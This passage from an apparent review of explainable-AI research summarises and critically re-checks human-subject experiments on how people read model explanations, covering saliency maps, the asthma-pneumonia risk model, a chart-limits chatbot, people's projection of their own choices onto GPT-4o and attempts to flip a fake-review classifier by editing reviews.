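Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first checks whether the displayed chart can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, about half of whom saw local feature importance while the rest saw response curves. Within each half, one group had only the chart and a short note about it, another had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no other chart, and the third had the full chatbot.

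People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants with the chart in view. Six of the ten were outside the chart's scope, so the correct answer to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Chart and support | All ten questions | Within scope | Out of scope |
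|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, no chatbot | 49.3% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Feature importance, limits only | 61.5% | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Feature importance, full chatbot | 76.0% | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, no chatbot | 40.1% | about 76% | 16.4% |
| Response curves, limits only | 49.2% | about 72% | 34.3% |
| Response curves, full chatbot | 72.0% | about 89% | 60.6% |

For feature importance, the scores on the two kinds of question imply overall scores of 44.3% without the chatbot and 71.6% with the full version, not the published 49.3% and 76.0%. The improvement is almost the same either way. For response curves, the approximate within-scope scores are calculated from the other two columns. The difference between about 76% and 89% matches the published gain of 13.4 points. The 72% for the limits-only group is doubtful because it would put that group 17 points behind the full chatbot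 group, and Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

Without the chatbot, people read the charts fairly well but seldom recognized what the charts left out, as in 2023. They missed these gaps even though the introduction had told everyone to judge whether the chart gave enough information. Explaining the limits helped with both charts, and showing a suitable alternative helped significantly more.

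### Learning the limits or learning to say "cannot tell"

The overall scores can't show what people learned. Someone who answered "cannot tell" to all ten questions would score 60%, which is higher than both groups without a chatbot and close to the 61.5% scored by people who learned only the limits of the feature importance chart. The chatbot might simply have made people more cautious.

If the chatbot had only made people more cautious, they should have done worse on the questions that the chart could answer. For feature importance, accuracy on out-of-scope questions rose from 28.7% to 65.7%, which means that about 52% of the would-be wrong answers became "cannot tell". If people had switched the same share of their within-scope answers, their accuracy on those questions would have fallen from 67.6% to about 32%, but it rose to 80.4%. The same calculation for response curves predicts a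 fall from about 76% to 36%, and accuracy rose there too. Even the doubtful 72% is well above the roughly 59% that indiscriminate caution would have produced in that group. The chatbot clearly taught people to distinguish questions the chart could answer from those it could not.

They may have done this without understanding why the limits exist. The test used five types of question, and the instructions for the chatbot suggested similar ones, such as whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would raise the score. Someone could remember that the answer to such questions was "cannot tell" without understanding that a contribution compares an applicant with the average. Testing people on new types of out-of-scope question, or on an unfamiliar chart, would show whether they could work out a limit for themselves.

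The comparison with the groups that had no chatbot is also uneven, because chatbot users were given the goal of finding out what the chart could and could not show and spent about six minutes longer on the study. These differences may explain some of their improvement. The difference between the two chatbots is better evidence, because both groups had the same instructions and asked about the same number of questions. The full version raised out-of-scope accuracy by a further 16.0 points for feature importance and 26.3 points for response curves.

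Even with the full chatbot, people gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the out-of-scope questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the charts to understand, even though some had missed most of a chart's limits and others had learned many of them. However, people who had learned only the limits of the feature importance chart rated it as less detailed, although it was the same chart.

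### Long words and colored sentences

People can also misjudge information that an explanation does show. Many explanations of text models color each word by its importance, so readers only have to judge how strong a color is. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues randomly colored the words in 150 sentences from reviews and asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They then used a statistical model to estimate whether a word's length, position or other properties affected its rating when color was held constant.

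Color had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that a longer word looks more important because it covers a larger colored area. Length also affected the ratings of 25 German speakers, though the effect leveled off at about 15 letters. It mattered again in a study with 60 people where the colors came from a real model's importance scores.

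Position had a less consistent effect. A word's place within its sentence made a significant difference only in the German study. In both studies with random colors, people gave higher ratings later in the sequence of 150 sentences. Anyone who inspects many outputs in one sitting could therefore read more into the same shade at the end than at the start.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia. Word length again distorted the ratings, with both random values and SHAP values. A word's place in the sentence had no significant effect when the values were random. The colors of neighboring words also affected the ratings. In the random test, a strongly colored "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase, while an unrelated neighbor made the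 word beside it seem less important by contrast. Neighbors also affected the ratings with SHAP values, but in a different pattern.

Changing the display can remove some of these distortions. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colors with bars that did not get wider for longer words, the effect of word length disappeared. Most of the other distortions remained, including a tendency to judge a word's importance by comparing it with the rest of the sentence.

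## Experiments on explanations that fit or contradict people's beliefs

People judge an explanation partly by what they already believe about the subject, as the email users did when they called a program's keywords "arbitrary". But a feature can look wrong even when the explanation correctly reports that the model uses it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned if-then rules from patient records, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The table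 uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem.

| | Died under the care they received | Would have died if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 30% |
| No asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model trained on the records learns the first column and correctly rates patients with asthma as less likely to die. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the second column, in which patients with asthma are more likely to die.

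Someone who reads that asthma lowers the predicted risk could draw three conclusions:

- The explanation is wrong, and the model doesn't lower its score for asthma.
- The model is wrong, because it has learned an accident or error in the data that won't hold for new patients.
- The explanation and the model are both right about the records, but the data hide a cause, such as intensive care.

Running the model on two patients who differ only in asthma would show whether asthma changes its prediction. Checking its predictions for new patients who receive the same care would show whether those predictions are accurate. Identifying the hidden cause requires information about treatment. Someone who can only inspect the model can't run either test, and can recognize the hidden cause only if they already know how hospitals treat asthma.

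Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, with added terms for pairs of features, on 46 features of pneumonia patients from the same project. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The plotted curves could not misrepresent the model, because they were the model itself. It was also the most accurate of the five models they compared, so a general failure to predict deaths is unlikely. But none of the 46 features recorded intensive care. They warn that a feature's curve can change when other features are added, so including a record of treatment might have changed the effect of asthma in the model.

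They suggest removing the asthma effect or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Whether the model needs this repair depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the care patients actually receive.

### Expecting a model to decide as one would oneself

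In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by expecting a model to decide as they would. The theory covers image classifiers explained by saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. In their theory, people compare the map with the regions they would have pointed to as reasons for each possible label, then shift their expectation towards the label whose regions match best.

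For a picture x, a map e and a label c, the theory uses Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

P(c | x) is the probability a person gives to the classifier choosing label c before they see the map, and P(c | e, x) is the probability afterwards. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the map fits the explanation they would have given for c. The sum covers all the labels on offer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The fit falls exponentially as the two explanations become less alike:

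p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[−λ(1 − s)]

Here s is the similarity between the map and the person's own explanation, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern), and λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a classifier will label a picture "toaster" rather than "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those they would mark for a quill. If λ is 4, the map fits "quill" about 7.4 times as well as "toaster", and the probability of "quill" rises from 20% to 65%. If the map instead highlights an empty corner and resembles neither explanation, it fits both labels equally well, and the person remains 80% sure of "toaster". So according to the theory, a map that looks nothing like the explanations people expect will not change their predictions, even if it is faithful.

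To test this, Yang and colleagues used 89 pictures, 59 of which a classifier had mislabeled. Participants saw the true label and one alternative for each picture and predicted which the classifier had chosen. Maps were shown to 46 participants but not to the other 41. Another 137 people marked the regions they considered important for one of the labels, and the researchers used the average markings as a substitute for the explanations that participants would have given.

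Without maps, people predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only a third of the pictures. Maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, predictions were worse with the map than without it. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's across the pictures (0.86).

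Part of that correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues took from the answers of the group without maps. The full theory predicted people's answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone, which is stronger evidence for the comparison step. The 73% is weaker evidence that people projected their own choices onto the classifier, because the pictures were easy and anyone who assumed that the classifier was accurate would have given the same answers.

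Researchers can separate projection from faith in the model's accuracy by using choices with no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make nine choices involving money. The participants then predicted an AI chatbot's average choices on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers used GPT-4o, which is now outdated. The table shows average choices out of 100 tokens in two of the problems.

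| Choice | People's own choice | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own average choice than to GPT-4o's. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average also predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Generous people predicted a more generous chatbot even in a similar problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. People with more experience of AI did not project their own choices onto the chatbot noticeably less.

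When He and colleagues asked a second group of 300 to predict other people's choices, they projected their own choices about as strongly. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that people reason about a model as they would about another person. But the participants saw no explanations, and telling them that the chatbot was choosing for a human user may have encouraged them to expect human-like choices.

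### Beliefs about the task, the model and its errors

Someone who projects their own judgment onto a model will not expect it to make mistakes they wouldn't make. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes beliefs about the task, the model and the model's errors. In the pneumonia example, these are beliefs about which patients will die, which patients the model rates as high risk, and which patients it gets wrong.

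They prove that an explanation derived only from a model can improve a person's beliefs about the model even if the person knows nothing about the subject. But once that person can see the model's output, the explanation can't improve their beliefs about the task or the model's errors, because everything in the explanation comes from the model and the output is already the model's best answer.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language. The alien can learn from a highlighted "basketball" that the model associates that string of characters with sports. But it can't tell whether the association makes sense, so the highlight doesn't help it detect a mistake. A person who knows the language can ask whether the feature is relevant and whether it pushes the output in a sensible direction.

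Chen, Feng and colleagues then tested how such knowledge affects people's decisions. Participants saw a person's age and education, a prediction, and a statement of which feature was more important, then judged whether the person earned more than $50,000. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, without a real model, to fit or violate two beliefs: that education matters more than age, and that income rises with both. Of the 136 people who saw the feature names, 70 held both beliefs.

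Each of the 70 participants judged eight people, who were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle school education. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction. It lists the predictions for the younger people, which were reversed for the older people.

| Feature named as important | Prediction for the younger person | Which beliefs it fits | Agreement |
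|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Above $50,000 | Both | 90.71% |
| Age | Above $50,000 | Neither | 83.57% |
| Age | Below $50,000 | Income rises with age | 25.00% |
| Education | Below $50,000 | Education matters more | 22.14% |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the explanation must account for the difference of 7 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 140. The last two rows also share their predictions, and people agreed only four more times when the explanation for a low income was the person's youth than when it was their master's degree. The far larger drop between the second and third rows came when the prediction contradicted what people expected. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that people could have produced the larger gaps while ignoring the explanations entirely. Agreement averaged 71% among another 106 people who could not see the feature names, compared with 54%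 among those who could.

None of these figures shows whether people learned the model's rule. There was no sensible rule to learn, because the model predicted more than $50,000 for young people with master's degrees in two cases and less in two others.

A person can also know a rule and disagree with it. A doctor who has read that the pneumonia model lowers its risk score for patients with asthma can correctly predict how asthma will affect the next patient's score and still refuse to send that patient home. A study that measured only agreement would miss that the doctor had learned the rule.

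### Doubting the model or rethinking the feature

When a feature looks wrong, people may change their opinion of the model or of the feature. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, observed both reactions in a think-aloud study with 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half of the participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed people's professions from their online biographies.

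Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again with a model's prediction and either a LIME explanation or two similar cases. The similar cases came with the model's predictions and the true answers. The model was wrong about 6 of the 16 cases.

One participant objected that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor. When the model predicted "professor" at another point and highlighted medical words, the same participant decided that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the prediction. Other participants imagined a particular kind of engineer to make sense of the weight on that occupation.

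Rethinking a feature in this way can correct a mistaken belief, but it can also lead people to excuse a bad model. People can invent a reason for almost any feature, as some data scientists did when Kaur and colleagues showed them scrambled plots.

In 31 cases with LIME, participants had been right on their own and the model was wrong. They kept the right answer in 13 and switched to the model's wrong answer in 18. In eight of the 18, they had little confidence in their own judgment. In six they found the explanation agreeable, and in four they disagreed with the explanation but followed the model.

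Objecting to an explanation could also lead people to wrong answers. In six of the 95 cases where the participant and the model had both been right, the participant changed to a wrong answer after seeing the LIME explanation, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of a feature.

People made more accurate decisions when they saw similar cases, at about 71% on both tasks, than when they saw LIME explanations, at 61% and 64%. This is partly because the true answers let them check the model against something other than their own beliefs.

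Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested features that look wrong but improve a model's accuracy. Their models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, giving each word a single weight regardless of the phrase around it. The models treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review because satisfied customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". They treated "fit" as a sign of a negative review of car products because customers tend to mention it when a product does not fit.

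The 300 participants each judged four such words without being told how the model used them. They decided whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. People given no further information got the direction right half of the time. Of the words they got right, they thought the system should use only about half, although every word made the model more accurate.

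Qu and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing. For a word like "problems", guessing is more accurate than following the word's everyday meaning, which would always give the wrong answer. But the sample also included words with no clear leaning, so the average doesn't show how often a misleading word fooled people.

Some participants saw a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews that contained the word. They got the direction right significantly more often than people without help, but did not rate the system as more understandable or trustworthy. They also struggled to describe situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. Example reviews or common phrases helped people describe such situations. Combining the chart with either of these improved both people's judgments and their ratings of the system, though none of the aids made people significantly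 more confident in their answers.

The chart showed people that the association was real, and the phrases helped them see why it existed. For the asthma rule, a count of deaths would show that the association is real, and a note about intensive care would help explain it.

### When prior knowledge helps and when it misleads

The asthma rule shows the value of prior knowledge, because a reader who didn't know that asthma was dangerous would have had no reason to question it. The rule also made the researchers wary of models they couldn't inspect. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and worried that they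 might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

But prior knowledge did not help people spot every suspicious pattern. The 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and researchers on the original project had not recognized these patterns as problems. In Qu and colleagues' study, people often rejected useful features because of what they knew the words usually meant.

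Prior knowledge can also make a bad explanation look good. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests that people rate saliency maps more highly when the maps highlight the words they would have chosen themselves. It reports that the researchers themselves did this when they first evaluated their maps. Such ratings measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

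An explanation can win people's approval without describing the model's reasoning. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people saw varying amounts of material about a discriminatory model, none of which gave insight into how it worked or its possible biases. Those who saw the most agreed with the model more, trusted it more and raised fewer concerns about fairness than those who saw the least.

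Other recent experiments tested how people react when an AI system contradicts their answer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed an illness and then received advice from an AI system. Their confidence rose when it agreed with them but barely fell when it disagreed. This small drop is an average over 176 cases in which people kept their diagnosis and became slightly less confident, and 148 in which they switched and were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

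People are only moderately good at judging when to abandon their own choice for an AI system's suggestion. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the suggestion differed from a person's first choice. People with experience of AI switched to the suggestion 47% of the time when it was right and 32% of the time when it was wrong. For people without experience, the rates were 51% and 40%. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that some participants used misaligned explanations to support what they already believed, while others examined them closely and changed their minds.

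An explanation that contradicts a reader's beliefs is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the explanation, the model, the data or the belief is wrong. Readers can judge this better if they know how the data were produced, such as which patients receive intensive care, than if they know only that asthma is dangerous. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment also explains the results for chronic lung disease and chest pain, but they recommend investigating further before removing or editing either effect.

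## Experiments comparing fixed explanations with ones people can explore

A reader who doubts an explanation and has editing access can change the suspicious feature and run the model again. How much this helps depends partly on how well the reader chooses changes and interprets the results. Psychologists had already studied the similar question of whether people learn what causes what in a system better by watching it or by intervening in it.

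### Watching a system and intervening in it

In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003), Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues gave people three tasks of this kind. People could distinguish competing causal hypotheses to some degree by watching alone, but they did substantially better when they could intervene and see the effects. Steyvers and colleagues modeled people as rational learners who choose the intervention they expect to narrow down the possibilities most (the one with the highest expected information gain). In the loan example, submitting an applicant at (50, 2) would eliminate two of the four candidate rules, while submitting one at (60, 8) would eliminate none, because every rule approves it.

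An earlier experiment shows in more detail what goes wrong when people only watch. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to work out what made a test, such as a rocket launch, succeed. The students saw whether the temperature and pressure were high or low, then whether the rocket launched. In the system that generated the results, high temperature raised the pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time. Temperature affected the launch only through pressure. The table shows the 50 trials the students watched.

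| Temperature | Pressure | Launched | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16 | 4 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 25 |

The students then chose among five diagrams of the possible causes. After watching, they overwhelmingly chose the one showing temperature and pressure as separate causes of the launch. The table is hard to reconcile with that choice, because if temperature and pressure had been independent, about half of the 20 high-pressure trials would have had a low temperature, and none did.

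In another task with a different story, the same students could set one of the two variables themselves on each of 50 trials. This let them see high pressure at a low temperature, a combination that never occurred when they only watched, and learn that it still worked 80% of the time. The bias towards separate causes disappeared, and the correct diagram became the most common choice. But most students chose a wrong diagram, and the group's choices did not differ significantly from random guessing.

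The students' estimates of the chance of a successful launch improved more clearly. Once someone knows that the pressure is high, the temperature adds no information about the launch. After intervening, 19 of the 33 students gave the same estimate whether or not the question mentioned high temperature, compared with 8 after watching. Correlated features in a predictive model pose a similar problem.

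*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four further experiments testing whether the advantage arises because intervening produces information that watching doesn't. Again, people who intervened chose the right causal model more often, and two of the experiments ruled out differences in information as the reason. Lagnado and Sloman attribute the advantage to timing, because someone who has just changed one thing can assume that it caused whatever changes next.

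It is uncertain how far this applies to predictive models. The students had to discover the direction of each cause, whereas people dealing with a bank's model already know that the application determines the decision, so a cue about direction is less useful to them. But the timing may still help them connect a change in the output with the feature they just altered, especially if they would otherwise have to compare two cases that differ in several ways.

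### An admissions model with adjustable profiles

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared fixed and adjustable displays of the same model. They invented 100 applicants to a master's program, using a public university's statistics, and two of the researchers labeled each one as a strong reject, weak reject, weak accept or strong accept. They trained a linear model to reproduce those labels from 15 features, such as test scores and grades. The 199 participants came from an online labor market, and about 70% of them had little or no knowledge of algorithms.

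The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group saw only a list of the features. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the model's decisions. Two could only browse a fixed set of profiles, while the other two could change any feature and see the new decision. One group of each kind also saw a bar chart of how the weighted features added up to the applicant's total, with the cutoffs between the four decisions marked.

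Everyone then answered 12 questions about the model. Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant more, such as raising the verbal or the quantitative test score from 150 to 165. Five asked people to predict the model's decision or pick the applicant with the best chance. The other three were about features whose names Cheng and colleagues had hidden. One of these asked whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would improve an applicant's chances, reduce them or make no difference.

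Hiding the attribute names kept people from answering by common sense. Most people would say that better grades help an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the model. Participants had no such expectation about Unnamed Attribute 1, so they could answer correctly only by learning from the display or by luck.

The table shows the average results, calculated from the published regression.

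| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Fixed profiles, weights hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fixed profiles, weights shown | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable profiles, weights hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable profiles, weights shown | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

In Cheng and colleagues' table of results, only three of the four displays significantly improved scores over the control group's, though they write that all four did. The exception was fixed profiles without weights, the display closest to what most people see. It added 0.55 correct answers, with a standard error of 0.45, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

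In the main published result, adjustable profiles added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes, while visible weights added 1.09 correct answers. These figures probably overstate the advantage over fixed profiles, because the analysis seems to have combined the control group with the group that had fixed profiles and hidden weights. Its baseline of 4.88 correct answers lies between the control group's 4.63 and the other group's 5.18. In direct comparisons of the displays, adjustable profiles added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes, while visible weights added 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers. The benefit of adjusting profiles is still large, but the benefit of seeing the weights is less certain.

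Showing the weights of the admissions model's 15 features helped people, even though showing eight weights had not helped people predict apartment prices. The display may explain the difference. People who saw the apartment model's weights had to multiply and add for themselves, while the admissions chart showed the results of the arithmetic and marked the cutoffs.

Cheng and colleagues report only total scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the three questions with unnamed attributes. The control group's score suggests that common sense did not help much on the other questions either. If each question about alternative changes offered two choices, as in the published example, random guessing would have produced 4.3 to 4.7 correct answers, about the control group's 4.6. Common sense can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers assigned people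 at random.

One participant could not fully trust the model without knowing what the unnamed attributes were, complaining that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight." All five groups saw these attributes, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

A more serious uncertainty is whether people could still use the display during the quiz. According to the description of the procedure, they explored it and then completed a survey, which suggests that they couldn't. But the results refer to time spent using the displays "to answer quiz questions". If the display stayed open, people with adjustable profiles, unlike those with fixed profiles, could have entered the applicant from a question and copied the model's decision. The quiz would then partly have measured access to the answers.

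The scores suggest that few participants looked up answers during the quiz. They earned a bonus for correct answers, yet those with adjustable profiles and visible weights still got 4.5 of the 12 wrong on average. Participants without the weights could not always have looked up the answer, because two changes to an applicant can leave the decision in the same category even if one helps more. Removing the display before the quiz would have prevented anyone from looking up answers.

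People who could adjust profiles rated their own understanding about half a point higher than people who couldn't. Showing people the model's weights improved their quiz scores but had no significant effect on these ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart revealed how complicated the model was, which made people less sure of themselves. People with more technical experience also rated their understanding higher but did not score higher on the quiz.

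### Time, information and attention

People with adjustable profiles spent about four minutes longer on the task, and the extra time alone may explain why they learned more. The averages fit this explanation well. Compared with the control group, each of the four displays added between 0.41 and 0.52 correct answers per extra minute, and the displays that took longest added slightly less per minute.

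This pattern doesn't prove that time caused the improvement. There are only four displays to compare, and people may have stayed longer because there was more to discover. Someone who has browsed every fixed profile has little reason to continue, so making them look for another four minutes might not teach them anything. Cheng and colleagues did not hold time constant or report whether, within each group, people who stayed longer scored higher, so their results can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of time.

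The groups also had different information. The fixed display without weights contained 20 applicants, five for each decision, who differed in many features at once. Twenty decisions in four categories are far too few to determine the weights of 15 features. People with adjustable profiles could create as many applicants as they liked, including pairs who differed in only one feature.

Changing one feature is still not always informative. In a design workshop before the experiment, one participant could not tell whether the program had registered a change, because the decision stayed the same. The researchers then added a loading animation and refreshed the decision after every change. But an unchanged decision could mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the applicant's total moved without crossing a cutoff. A chart of the weighted features should resolve this ambiguity, because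 its bars move even when the decision does not. Yet there was no sign that showing the weights helped more when people could adjust profiles. It added 0.6 correct answers with adjustable profiles and 0.8 with fixed ones.

Fixed displays such as response curves and counterfactuals can also show what happens when one feature changes, but Cheng and colleagues did not include them. They found that adjusting profiles was better than browsing unrelated ones, with or without a chart of the weights, but they did not compare it with reading a well-chosen set of changes made by someone else.

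In *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm*, Zhou, Sheng and Howley (2020) came closer to giving both groups the same information. They taught people about Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that uses a student's right and wrong answers to estimate whether the student has mastered a skill. It uses four probabilities: that the student already knew the skill, that they learn it from one exercise, that they guess correctly without knowing it, and that they answer incorrectly despite knowing it.

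Suppose the algorithm gives a student a 50% chance of having mastered a skill, and the probabilities of guessing, slipping and learning are 20%, 10% and 10%. After a correct answer, the chance that the student already knew the skill is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The algorithm then accounts for the possibility that the student learned from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 0.84. After a wrong answer, the same two steps give 0.11 and then 0.20.

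The interactive version of the tutorial had buttons and animations that let people see how right and wrong answers affected the estimate. In the static version, the researchers replaced these with a few sentences covering the same concepts. They analyzed tests taken by 88 people, 40 who used the interactive tutorial and 48 who used the static one, and adjusted the scores for how much each person already knew about probability.

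Scores did not differ significantly between the two versions of the tutorial. People with the static tutorial scored about five percentage points higher on average, but this difference was significant only when the analysis accounted for education. That result is weak because some combinations of education and tutorial contained only four or five people. Among the 35 people with bachelor's degrees, the largest education group, scores were almost identical for the two versions. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small.

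This experiment weakens the case that interaction helps regardless of its content, but it does not directly test editing access. Participants learned how an algorithm works in general, and the researchers knew in advance which concepts to explain, so a few sentences could replace the buttons. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model has no such explanation, and the main benefit of editing may be that it lets people answer questions nobody anticipated.

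Attention is a third possible cause. To change an applicant's profile, people have to choose which feature to change, and they will probably look more carefully at the result if they have guessed what it will be. Ready-made explanations can have the opposite effect. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, data scientists who had plots stopped investigating early. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, may have helped people partly because they had to ask it questions.

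Researchers could separate these causes by recording one person's edits and replaying them at the same speed to another person, who would see the same changes without choosing them. If both learned equally well, a fixed explanation containing the right changes could replace editing access. If the person who made the edits learned more, choosing the changes would have some benefit.

### Editing hotel reviews to change the output

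In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants worked with models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of them could edit the reviews, and only the explanations differed. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with nearly 90% for the models. Participants therefore had few useful beliefs about which words mattered, so using this task served much the same purpose as hiding the names of features.

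For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that output and, if possible, change the output. The output and the model's confidence updated as they typed. They could rephrase the review or change irrelevant details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but could not change the experience it described, for example by inventing rude staff.

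People saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. Some groups saw explanations during training, but not during the test. Everyone could still edit the test reviews and watch the output change. On average, people made 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts over the 90-minute session.

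One model was linear and gave each word a weight, and the other was BERT, a now-outdated neural language model. Some people working with BERT saw words highlighted by LIME or by integrated gradients, a method that estimates each word's contribution by moving gradually from a neutral input to the actual review. Others saw words highlighted according to the weights of a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. A final group saw these highlights and a list of global cue words, the 20 that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that did so for "fake".

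| Model and explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no explanation | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
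| BERT, the same weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, which stayed between 53% and 61% correct, when random guessing would get about 50%. These figures combine guesses from training and the test, so they may not reflect some improvement towards the end. But they show that hundreds of edited outputs are not enough to make people good at predicting a model that uses thousands of words. The admissions model was much easier to explore, because it had only 15 features and people could change each one separately.

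At test, only the cue words significantly increased the share of outputs that people flipped, from 12.4% to 31.6%. The linear model's word weights had helped a great deal during training, when highlights showed people which words to change, but the advantage nearly disappeared once the highlights were removed. People who had trained with the weights still reduced the linear model's confidence slightly more, by 8.9 points instead of 5.9. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but the confidence interval in their table includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0).

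The cue words helped people change the model's outputs but not predict them, which they remained almost unable to do. Predicting an output requires judging the combined effect of every word in the review, while people may only need to remember a few powerful words and add or remove them to change it. They seem to have done this, because about 18% of their insertions at test included a cue word, even though the list was no longer on the screen.

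Explanations also influenced which changes people tried. Between 43% and 67% of the first words they replaced were in the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with about 20% if they had chosen words at random. LIME had the strongest influence, but edits to its highlighted words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation. An explanation that highlights the wrong words can therefore lead people to waste their edits.

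The experiment cannot show how much editing access helped, because every group had it. The difference between 12.4% and 31.6% measures what the highlights and cue words added for people who could edit. People who studied the cue words next to fixed reviews might have flipped just as many outputs at test, or the cue words might have been useless without the chance to try them out during training. To find out, researchers would have to compare people given the same explanation with and without editing access.

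Arora and colleagues regard their failure to improve participants' predictions as stronger evidence than earlier failures, because their participants could test their ideas on the model. Their argument is reasonable as far as it concerns how much help people received. But comparing their results with those of Hase and Bansal would not reveal the effect of editing, because the two experiments used different models, texts and participants. A suitable comparison group would have seen the same reviews and explanations without being able to edit during training, then taken the same editing test.

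### Explanations without a chance to correct the model

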